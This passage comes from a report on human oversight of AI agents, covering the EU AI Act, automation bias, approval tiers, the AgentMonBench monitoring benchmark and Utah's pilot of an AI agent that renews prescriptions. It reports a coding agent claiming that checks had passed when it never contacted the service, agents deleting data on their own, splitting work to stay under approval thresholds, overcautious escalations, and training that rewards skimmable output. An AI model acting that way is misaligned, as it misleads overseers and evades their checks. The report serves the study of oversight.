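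| Confirming an action | One proposed tool call and whatever the display shows with it | A wrong drug, dose, table or gain | An earlier mistake that makes the call look right |
| Watching | Tool calls and readings as they arrive | Oscillation, repeated failures, a run that strays from its task | Anything faster than the person can react |
| Reviewing the result | The final records and, if someone kept it, the whole run | A wrong end state or a skipped check | Harm that has already happened |
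| Stopping and restoring | The current state and the last good copy | Further damage from an error someone has noticed | Errors nobody has noticed, or that nobody can undo |

In the lithium case, a doctor would probably have approved both the plan and the prescription. She could have noticed that the test result was old only if the display showed its date, and she could have found the scanned letter only by looking for it. The best chance to prevent the error came before the run, when somebody at the clinic could have written that a kidney test must be recent and may come from any laboratory. Catching one bad renewal would have protected one patient, but that rule would have applied to every later renewal.

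In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise coding agents and found four kinds of oversight work: configuring the agent before giving it a task, planning with it, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing its output. Earlier research on oversight had mostly looked at monitoring and review.

A stop button is easy to provide, but Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Even if the enterprise agent's button works perfectly, it can't prevent a change that the database commits before anyone can press the button.

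### What European law requires

The EU AI Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, who supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider's part is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as at 27 July 2026. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. They can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

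- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case deserves
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, in paragraph 2, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A clinic therefore can't meet this duty by naming a receptionist who has no authority to refuse a renewal.

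Neither provision requires a person to approve every action or to catch a minimum share of errors. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. If the hospital agent counts as high-risk, the Act would allow one competent pharmacist to supervise many renewals, as long as that is proportionate to the risk.

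Stopping an agent does not necessarily leave the system in a safe state. The factory agent's last gain setting stays in the controller, so the line may go on oscillating after the agent is switched off. A stopped hospital agent leaves renewal requests unanswered. The enterprise agent may have made only half of a set of changes that make sense only together. In each case, somebody has to decide in advance what should happen to the unfinished work.

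The AI Act asks for awareness of automation bias, a tendency that works mostly without people noticing it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context of its use. A supplier can put a warning on the approval screen, but the clinic decides whether the pharmacist has twenty seconds or five minutes to review each renewal. The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover time for review, though the article that sets out this duty doesn't mention time.

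Inspectors also lack an obvious way to check whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but finding out whether a pharmacist still reads the renewals late in the afternoon requires an experiment with pharmacists.

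### What happened in control rooms and cockpits

The problem of supervising automation arose in industrial plants and aircraft long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when designers automate everything they can and leave a person to watch for trouble. Its examples come mainly from process plants, with some from the flight deck.

An operator's skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of gain and timing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in few steps, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the process like a beginner. This matters for the factory agent because its whole job is to set gains. An engineer who hasn't tuned the line in two years will have to take over when the line behaves strangely, which requires more skill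 than usual.

Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades when they stop controlling it, because they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. A pharmacist who has only ever reviewed an agent's renewals would be in the same position.

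Operators lose attention much sooner than they lose skill. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies since Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that people can't watch for rare abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

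People check automation less closely the better it works. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor poorly once a system had run acceptably for a long time. In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list reliability, consistency, workload and how clearly a system displays its state among the factors that affect monitoring. They call overreliance "misuse" and neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. The pharmacist could therefore learn to ignore a display that warns her about every tenth renewal.

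Bainbridge pointed out that when a computer is given decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the person can't verify each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A supervisor is in much the same position when an agent has read forty documents before proposing a payment.

Some of the old findings favour supervision. Bainbridge thought that people could take over manually if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

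### Why fewer errors can make review worth less

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose an agent makes N proposals, a share p of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones. Then

errors removed = N × p × c

errors left = N × p × (1 − c)

For example, an early version of an agent might get 1% of 1,000 proposals wrong, and an alert reviewer might catch 60% of the errors. A later version might get only 0.1% wrong, but the reviewer is now used to correct proposals and catches 20% of the errors.

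| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 1 |
| Errors removed by the reviewer | 6 | 0.2 |
| Errors left | 4 | 0.8 |
| Review time per error removed, at one minute a proposal | 2.8 hours | 83 hours |

Patients are better off with the later version because fewer errors get through. But nearly all the improvement came from the agent, and the reviewer now removes only one error in every 5,000 proposals. A clinic would be wrong to still describe her approval as its main safeguard.

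Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. If this reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of them, she turns down about ten good renewals per thousand with either version of the agent. That may be acceptable with the early version, where she also removes six errors. With the later version, she makes about fifty needless refusals for each error she stops.

The share of proposals a reviewer accepts is a poor measure of how carefully she works. The later agent's proposals are correct 99.9% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of them, and someone who clicked "approve" without reading would accept 100%. To tell the two reviewers apart, the clinic has to know which proposals were wrong.

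A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how the error appears. The same pharmacist might catch nearly every tenfold overdose but almost no renewals that rest on a missing letter. If she reads only the agent's summary, her mistakes will tend to coincide with the agent's. Multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both miss an error would then be misleading, as it is for any two safeguards whose failures share a cause.

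### How people supervise agents now

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who aimed for efficient oversight of agents and accepted that it would be imperfect. Reviewing agent-written code was hard, and some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These developers should be among the better supervisors, because they understand the technology and can read what it produces. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, 16 used agents several times a week and 12 used them daily.

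*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports other shortcuts from these interviews. Developers assumed an agent would follow its plan, and they became distant from the code they had to review. Experts also relied too much on the agent when they worked slightly outside their field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

These interviews show that the shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how many errors they let through. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because developers at other firms were bound by confidentiality agreements. The other five described similar experiences. The findings are still weak evidence about pharmacists, who can't run a test suite on a prescription and may know less about how the agent fails.

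In 2026, two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, each told American standards officials that users who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny. However, when Anthropic measured how people used its own agents, it found that experienced users let the agent proceed without asking more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from confirming each action to watching and stepping in, which suits a programmer who can restore earlier versions of files. Without a count of the errors they missed, it is unclear whether they supervised better or worse than new users.

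### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is the strongest general case against relying on human approval as companies now arrange it.

Because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, someone has to judge its actions during the run. In practice, the user does this while also trying to get a job done. The plan, tool calls and agent's reasoning arrive faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. As they delegate more, they practise the work less and become less able to recognise mistakes. The operators Bainbridge described also lost skills this way, but they had only a limited number of dials to watch.

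Mitchell and colleagues then describe a further risk that has no counterpart in a control room. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it if approval counts as success and nobody checks whether the approved actions were right.

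Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and report no experiment of their own. For the earlier steps, they draw on old and broad research on automation, but some of their evidence on language models is weak, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a model to write essays, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. A direct test would follow the same pharmacists for months and count the planted or known errors they missed. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such test for agents, so the claim that overseeing an agent itself causes the decline is plausible but unproven.

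Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help only people who read them critically, and that a wrong explanation can anchor the reader to a wrong answer. They also doubt that better-behaved models will make supervision unnecessary, partly because developers train those models on the same human preferences.

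A stronger reply is that these criticisms are mostly right but don't rule out human approval altogether. Constant approval requests wear people out, but a person can make a few decisions a day well if the display shows the information they need and somebody can undo a mistake. Doctors and engineers already do this when a colleague asks for a second opinion.

An invented example shows how sending the pharmacist fewer cases could help. It again uses 1,000 renewals, of which 10 are wrong. A filter sends her 50 of them, including 8 of the wrong ones. Because about one case in six is now wrong, and she has time for each, she catches 75% of the errors she sees and removes 6. The alert reviewer in the earlier table removed the same number but had to read 20 times as many cases. However, two wrong renewals go out unreviewed, and if the filter picks up only 4 of the 10, she can remove only 3. The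 approach therefore depends on how well the filter picks out doubtful cases. The agent's own confidence is a poor choice of filter, because the agent showed no uncertainty in the lithium case.

Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept much of this reply, since they recommend limiting which actions need approval to save attention for decisions that require judgement. The remaining dispute is whether reviewers keep their skills when they are rarely asked for approval. A pharmacist who sees only the 50 difficult cases out of 1,000 loses the routine ones that taught her to recognise a normal case. Bainbridge made the same point about automation in general, arguing that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

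### Reserving approval for consequential actions

The most common adaptation is to sort actions by how much harm they can do and whether they can be reversed, and to require approval only above a certain level. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by users. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked the user to confirm actions with consequences outside the browser, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

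For the three agents in these examples, the levels might look like this.

| Agent | Acts alone, with later spot checks | Asks first | Has no permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Lowers a gain slightly on an empty line | Changes a gain during a batch | Changes a safety limit |
| Hospital | Renews a drug that needs no monitoring | Renews lithium, or proposes to refuse any renewal | Starts a new drug |
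| Enterprise | Corrects one customer's address | Changes more than 100 rows | Deletes a table or a backup |

Refusals are in the middle column because they look cautious but can do harm. Software outside the model has to enforce the last column.

Setting the approval level by type of action is easy to automate but often wrong, because the same change in a controller's gain can be harmless or dangerous. The level therefore has to depend on the state of the plant or patient as well as the tool call, and the software that assigns it can rely on the same outdated record as the agent. A delay can also keep an action reversible for longer. Holding a doubtful prescription for two hours before it goes to the pharmacy might be more useful than requiring an extra signature.

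An agent can stay under any row limit, including the approval threshold, by splitting a task into smaller changes. A person who approves related changes as one batch, shown as a before-and-after comparison, is more likely to notice this than someone who confirms each change separately. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review partly for this reason, but it works for the enterprise agent only if the database does not apply the changes until the person has decided.

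Several companies have arrived at similar tiers, which shows that the design is practical to build. But their product descriptions don't include a comparison that would show how many errors the approvals catch. In such a comparison, reviewers of similar skill would handle the same cases, containing errors known to the experimenters, with some reviewers approving every action and others only the risky ones.

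Many schemes also relax the tiers as the agent builds up a good record. The physician review in the Utah renewal pilot is an early example. A short record of approvals is weak evidence that the agent is reliable, especially if the reviewer has stopped reading before approving.

### Showing reviewers the choices that matter

A reviewer has a better chance of judging an agent's work well when given the right question instead of a long record. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can identify the choices in an agent's work that a person ought to check, and point to the evidence for each. The benchmark has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

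In the first part, Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from project documentation but left the code unchanged. The model has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining requirements don't cover. The clinic's specification in the lithium case had a similar gap.

For the second part, the researchers changed what the code did in five places per project, 500 in all, for example by scoring answers on similarity instead of an exact match. They kept only changes that left the project's existing tests passing. A developer who took passing tests as proof of correctness, as some interviewees did, would have accepted all of these changes.

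The third part uses records of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In each session, the user objected to something the agent had decided on its own, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The model receives the record up to that objection and has to identify the decision.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models with and without what they call an evidence graph. Software that uses no model sorts the record into units, each linking a request, the agent's action and its response, and keeps a reference to each unit's original text. For code, each unit links a condition, an operation and a result. The software then groups related units and gives the monitoring model this organised view instead of the raw record.

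The table gives results for five of the models. The middle column is the share of the real sessions in which the model pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence. The last column measures how closely the model located the altered code, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Real sessions, without → with graph | Altered code, without → with graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.67 |
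| Kimi K3 | 55% → 61% | 0.56 → 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% → 60% | 0.29 → 0.43 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% → 57% | 0.56 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% → 37% | 0.29 → 0.41 |

The graph raised both scores for all eight models. On real sessions the average gain was about six percentage points, which could easily be chance for a single model tested on 100 sessions. The improvement across all eight is more persuasive, though they all worked on the same sessions. Finding the evidence didn't guarantee understanding it, since GPT-5.6 Sol located the altered code much better with the graph but described the changes no better.

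Even the best models missed all the relevant evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions. A company that reviewed only the flagged decisions would have missed many that its own users later objected to. Without the graph, three models found a correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the sessions in the third with the shortest records, but only 42% in the third with the longest. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest third, where a reviewer needs the most help.

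The scores on real sessions probably overstate how well the monitors work, for two reasons. Every session contains a decision that a user objected to, so the scores don't measure how often the monitors give needless warnings in ordinary sessions. The benchmark also includes only decisions that a user noticed, so it leaves out the ones nobody noticed, which are those a supervisor most needs help with.

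All these scores measure models, not whether a person who receives a flagged decision then makes a better choice. Sun and colleagues come closest to testing this, in five research tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent. In one task, Codex reported that its checks of an outside service had passed, but it had only reused a stored response without contacting the service. With the review system added, it disclosed that the connection was untested. In another, Codex's plan named two goals without ranking them, and the review system asked the user, who decided which came first. Without the review system, Codex disclosed none of the five problems. Five selected cases can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often.

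A hospital version would need a note beside the approve button, such as "kidney result from one laboratory, eleven months old, scanned letters not searched". AgentMonBench does not show that its method would produce such a note from medical records, but the note would have given the lithium patient's doctor a reason to stop.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Real errors are rare, so a clinic that wants to measure its reviewers' catch rate has to add deliberate ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for agents and call the inserted errors canaries. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training.

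Suppose the hospital agent handles 100 renewals each working day and gets 0.1% of them wrong. The clinic would wait about two years for 50 real errors, and it would never learn about the ones that its pharmacist and everyone after her missed. If the clinic plants one error each working day, it will have 50 in ten weeks. If the pharmacist catches 30, her catch rate for errors of this kind is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. This estimate is rough, but it measures her checking far better than an acceptance rate does.

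The planted cases affect the result they are meant to measure. In this example, about ten of every eleven errors the pharmacist encounters are planted, which gives her more reason to stay alert than the agent's real record would. The 60% therefore holds only while the planting continues, and only for the kinds of errors that were planted. A set of wrong doses, for example, would not test whether she catches the missing letter.

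Responding to suggestions that more frequent events would keep operators attentive, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A clinic can avoid some of this loss of trust by telling the pharmacist after each decision whether the error was planted, so that her opinion of the agent rests on its real mistakes. The software must also stop any planted order that she approves before it reaches the pharmacy.

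Mitchell and colleagues see other risks in measuring reviewers. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer may use the results to judge staff instead of the system. Reviewers who know that the clinic counts missed errors may also start refusing anything unusual. To detect this with renewals, the clinic would also have to plant correct but odd-looking requests and count how many the reviewer wrongly refuses.

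Planting errors to test reviewers has a long history in screening, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test it on people who supervise agents. They also suggest signs of trouble that take less work to collect, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's actions get more complicated. Either could equally mean that the reviewer has become more efficient, so a clinic would still need some planted errors to tell the difference.

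### Rotation, practice and training

Rotation addresses the vigilance problem by giving people something else to do before their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, enforced breaks and shared shifts for long runs, but they present no trial of rotation with agents.

Old evidence suggests that rotating supervisors will be hard to get right. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If that takes as long as a person can stay attentive to a quiet screen, an engineer who rotates every half hour spends much of each turn catching up. Rotation suits the clinic better, because each renewal is a separate case and the pharmacist doesn't need to know about the previous one.

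People maintain their skills more reliably by practicing than by watching. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. The factory's engineers could tune the line themselves once a week, and the clinic could send some renewals to a pharmacist without showing her the agent's proposal. Deciding independently would keep her in practice, and the clinic could compare her decisions with the agent's.

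Mitchell and colleagues propose a stricter version in which the reviewer records her own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's decision can't anchor hers. This takes nearly as much time as doing the work without an agent, and Ephrath's operators show the risk of having people make the decision and then check the computer too. A clinic would do better to use this method on a sample of high-risk renewals than on all of them. Staff may also dislike it, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to curb their overreliance.

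Training can teach reviewers which errors to expect, but it can't cover errors nobody has imagined. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, using simulated events known to the trainer but not the trainee. She saw little sense in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to use their own judgment when the instructions didn't cover a problem. For example, a pharmacist who learns to ask where a kidney test result came from, and what the agent did not search, has some chance of handling a case that no manual covers.

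The reviewer's position in the organisation also matters. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who don't gain from an approval and dropping targets that reward speed. If the clinic measures its pharmacist by how many renewals she clears in an hour, a course on automation bias is unlikely to slow her down. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training that person. A company that buys an agent to save on staff may find that expense hard to justify, especially in years when nothing goes wrong.

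## Staged release and renewed checks after changes

A hospital can review everything a new agent does at first, and reduce the review as evidence builds up. New drugs reach patients in a similar way. Researchers try a compound in the laboratory, then in a few volunteers, then in larger trials, and regulators keep collecting reports of harm after the drug goes on sale. More people take the drug at each stage, but only if the results so far justify it. For an agent, the usual stages are a replay of old cases, shadow mode, use with every decision reviewed, and use with only a sample reviewed.

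### What each stage can reveal

In a replay, the agent works through old requests whose outcome the clinic already knows. This can't hurt anybody, and staff can pick out every old request with an overdue test instead of waiting for new ones. But the files contain only what somebody wrote down. If the agent asks a question that the doctor didn't ask, the file has no answer. An old file can also reveal the doctor's decision to the agent, for example when a later note mentions that the doctor stopped the drug.

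In shadow mode, the agent runs on live cases but its output has no effect, and staff compare that output with what people did. This tests the agent on the current mix of requests, with problems such as missing documents and slow servers. When the agent's output differs from a doctor's decision, someone still has to work out which was right.

Shadow mode also doesn't show what the agent's action would have caused. If the factory agent proposes a higher gain while the line keeps running on the old one, nobody learns whether the film would have started to oscillate. Shadow mode suits the enterprise agent better, because a company can apply the agent's changes to a copy of the database and compare it with the original at the end of the day. The hospital agent is harder to run in shadow mode if its job includes interviewing patients, since each patient would have to answer the doctor's questions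 and then the agent's.

Once the agent's decisions are used in real work, a person reviews each one, at first before it takes effect and in a later stage soon after. In a hospital, patients now answer the agent's questions, pharmacists query its prescriptions, and its notes enter the medical record. Reviewing a prescription for a blood-pressure tablet after the agent issues it adds little risk if a doctor reads the case the same day and can phone the patient, but reviewing the deletion of a database table afterwards is far too late. Both kinds of review depend on people reading carefully, which is harder to sustain because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily.

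In the last stage, reviewers read only a sample. Suppose a clinic renews 3,000 prescriptions a month, three of them wrongly, and doctors review a random 5%. The chance that the month's sample contains at least one of the three is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Over a year, the agent would make 36 wrong renewals and the doctors would see about two of them. Reviewing 10% of renewals would double that to about four. A random sample can show that a common error is becoming more frequent, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. The clinic would do better to review more renewals of high-risk drugs and fewer of the others.

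### What Utah allows an agent to do

Utah has begun to take a real prescription-renewal agent through the later stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive particular rules so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced such a waiver for Doctronic, a telehealth company, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

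The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI agent to renew some prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and it must be on a list of about 190 drugs. The agent may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs, co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

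A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. It asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the tests the drug calls for.
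4. It applies clinical guidelines, and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

The agent also has to escalate when the information conflicts, the case is complex, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

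Lithium isn't on the list, so this agent could not have renewed the prescription in the lithium case. Methotrexate and digoxin, two other drugs with a narrow safe range, are missing too. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, whose correct dose can depend on kidney function, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to a dangerous level. For these drugs the agent needs information about recent test results, and the workflow relies heavily on the patient to provide it.

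In board minutes published by the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*'s

 publisher, the state government, the chair of the medical board warned that the system's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, on purpose or not. In May 2026 the state considered whether to make access to the patient's electronic health record a condition of the pilot, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

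### Three phases and a disputed threshold

In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

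Press accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing a Politico report, put it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement puts it at 250 patients across all drugs. The list contains at least nine classes, so a per-class count would have required review of at least 2,250 prescriptions before release. A total of 250 patients averages little more than one per drug. Since most people take a few common drugs, phase one could end before anyone has asked for flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug on the list that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

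Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of every decision in that phase. The full review applies unless the office's director amends the plan in writing.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no pass marks. Utah's second renewal pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, does set them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Setting a pass mark in advance makes it harder for a company and a regulator to accept a disappointing result.

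### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results that the state published in May 2026 for the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

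Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the agent would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would run from about 86% to 95%. With 50 requests, the interval would run from about 78% to 98%.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. Counting approval by either physician raises the agreement rate to 97%. This count is generous because reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the rate. Some second physicians might also have questioned renewals that the first had approved. A fairer check would give them a random mix of approved and questioned renewals without revealing the first decision.

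According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison, since doctors differ over renewals. But the reviewers judged each renewal using the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, two physicians and the agent could all agree on the wrong decision.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, but until its results are published, the agreement rates are the company's own figures.

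The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Meanwhile, the state was adding other pilots, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies by October.

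### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this review a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

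The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was approving every renewal, and that the state's AI policy office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state also invited the board to examine the data, and the two have since formed a joint working group.

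The reply is convincing for phase one but doesn't settle the argument about the later phases, in which patients can receive a drug before any physician has looked at the case. The American College of Physicians (2026) pointed out in June that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself establish that an agent can safely work alone. The college wants independent evidence on missed problems, wrong approvals and wrong refusals before the state allows an agent to do so.

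The underlying disagreement is about what to compare the agent with. Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the board is holding the agent to a standard that ordinary care often fails to meet. However, a fault in one agent can affect every patient in the state who takes the same drug, while a careless doctor affects only her own patients.

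The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far left the matter to Utah and has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Controlled evidence from Kenya

Utah's published results include no comparison group, so they don't show whether patients do better or worse with the agent than without it. One of the largest controlled studies of a language model in routine care took place at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult over 39,849 visits. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

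Independent physicians then rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers included OpenAI and Penda staff.

AI Consult only advised clinicians, who saw the patients, wrote every prescription and could ignore a red signal. The study is therefore evidence for an AI that checks a clinician's decisions, but provides little evidence about an agent that issues renewals. Its design would apply to Utah much better than its result. The state could randomly assign requests to the agent or to ordinary care and have outside physicians, with access to the full record, judge both groups without knowing which was which.

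### Why the evidence ages

The Utah results apply to the system as it was during those five months. A new model may give different weight to the same facts. A reworded prompt can change which cases the agent escalates, and an updated laboratory tool can return results in different units. Evidence can also become outdated when nobody changes the software, for example because stored notes build up, a drug gets a new safety warning or a clinic takes on older patients.

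Even changes that look like improvements can need a new test. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many escalations overly cautious. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests at the published rates, the agent recommends 720 renewals and escalates 280, about 87 of them needlessly. Suppose that after tuning, it approves half of the needless escalations (about 43) but also a tenth of the appropriate ones (about 19), which a physician should have reviewed.

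| | Before tuning | Newly approved cases | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals recommended | 720 | 62 | 782 |
| Physicians would agree | 655 | 43 | 698 |
| Agreement rate | 91% | 69% | 89% |

The overall rate falls by only two points, which a company could easily put down to chance, but physicians would object to almost one in three of the newly approved cases. A retest therefore has to focus on the cases the change affects.

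The agreement allows Doctronic to use clinical outcomes in further training and to update its safety settings as evidence emerges. It does not specify which of these changes would return the pilot to an earlier phase. In commentary summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that after an institution accepts a tool, the vendor may change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

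### Approving changes in advance

An FDA procedure for medical devices would address part of this problem. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and once the agency has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan has three parts: a description of each planned change, the methods for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect each other.

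A company that sells software for detecting an irregular heartbeat might have a plan that covers retraining on data from new makes of recorder. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 95% of the irregular traces in a fixed test set and raise no more false alarms than the old version. If a version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. A change that gives the software a new use normally needs a new application.

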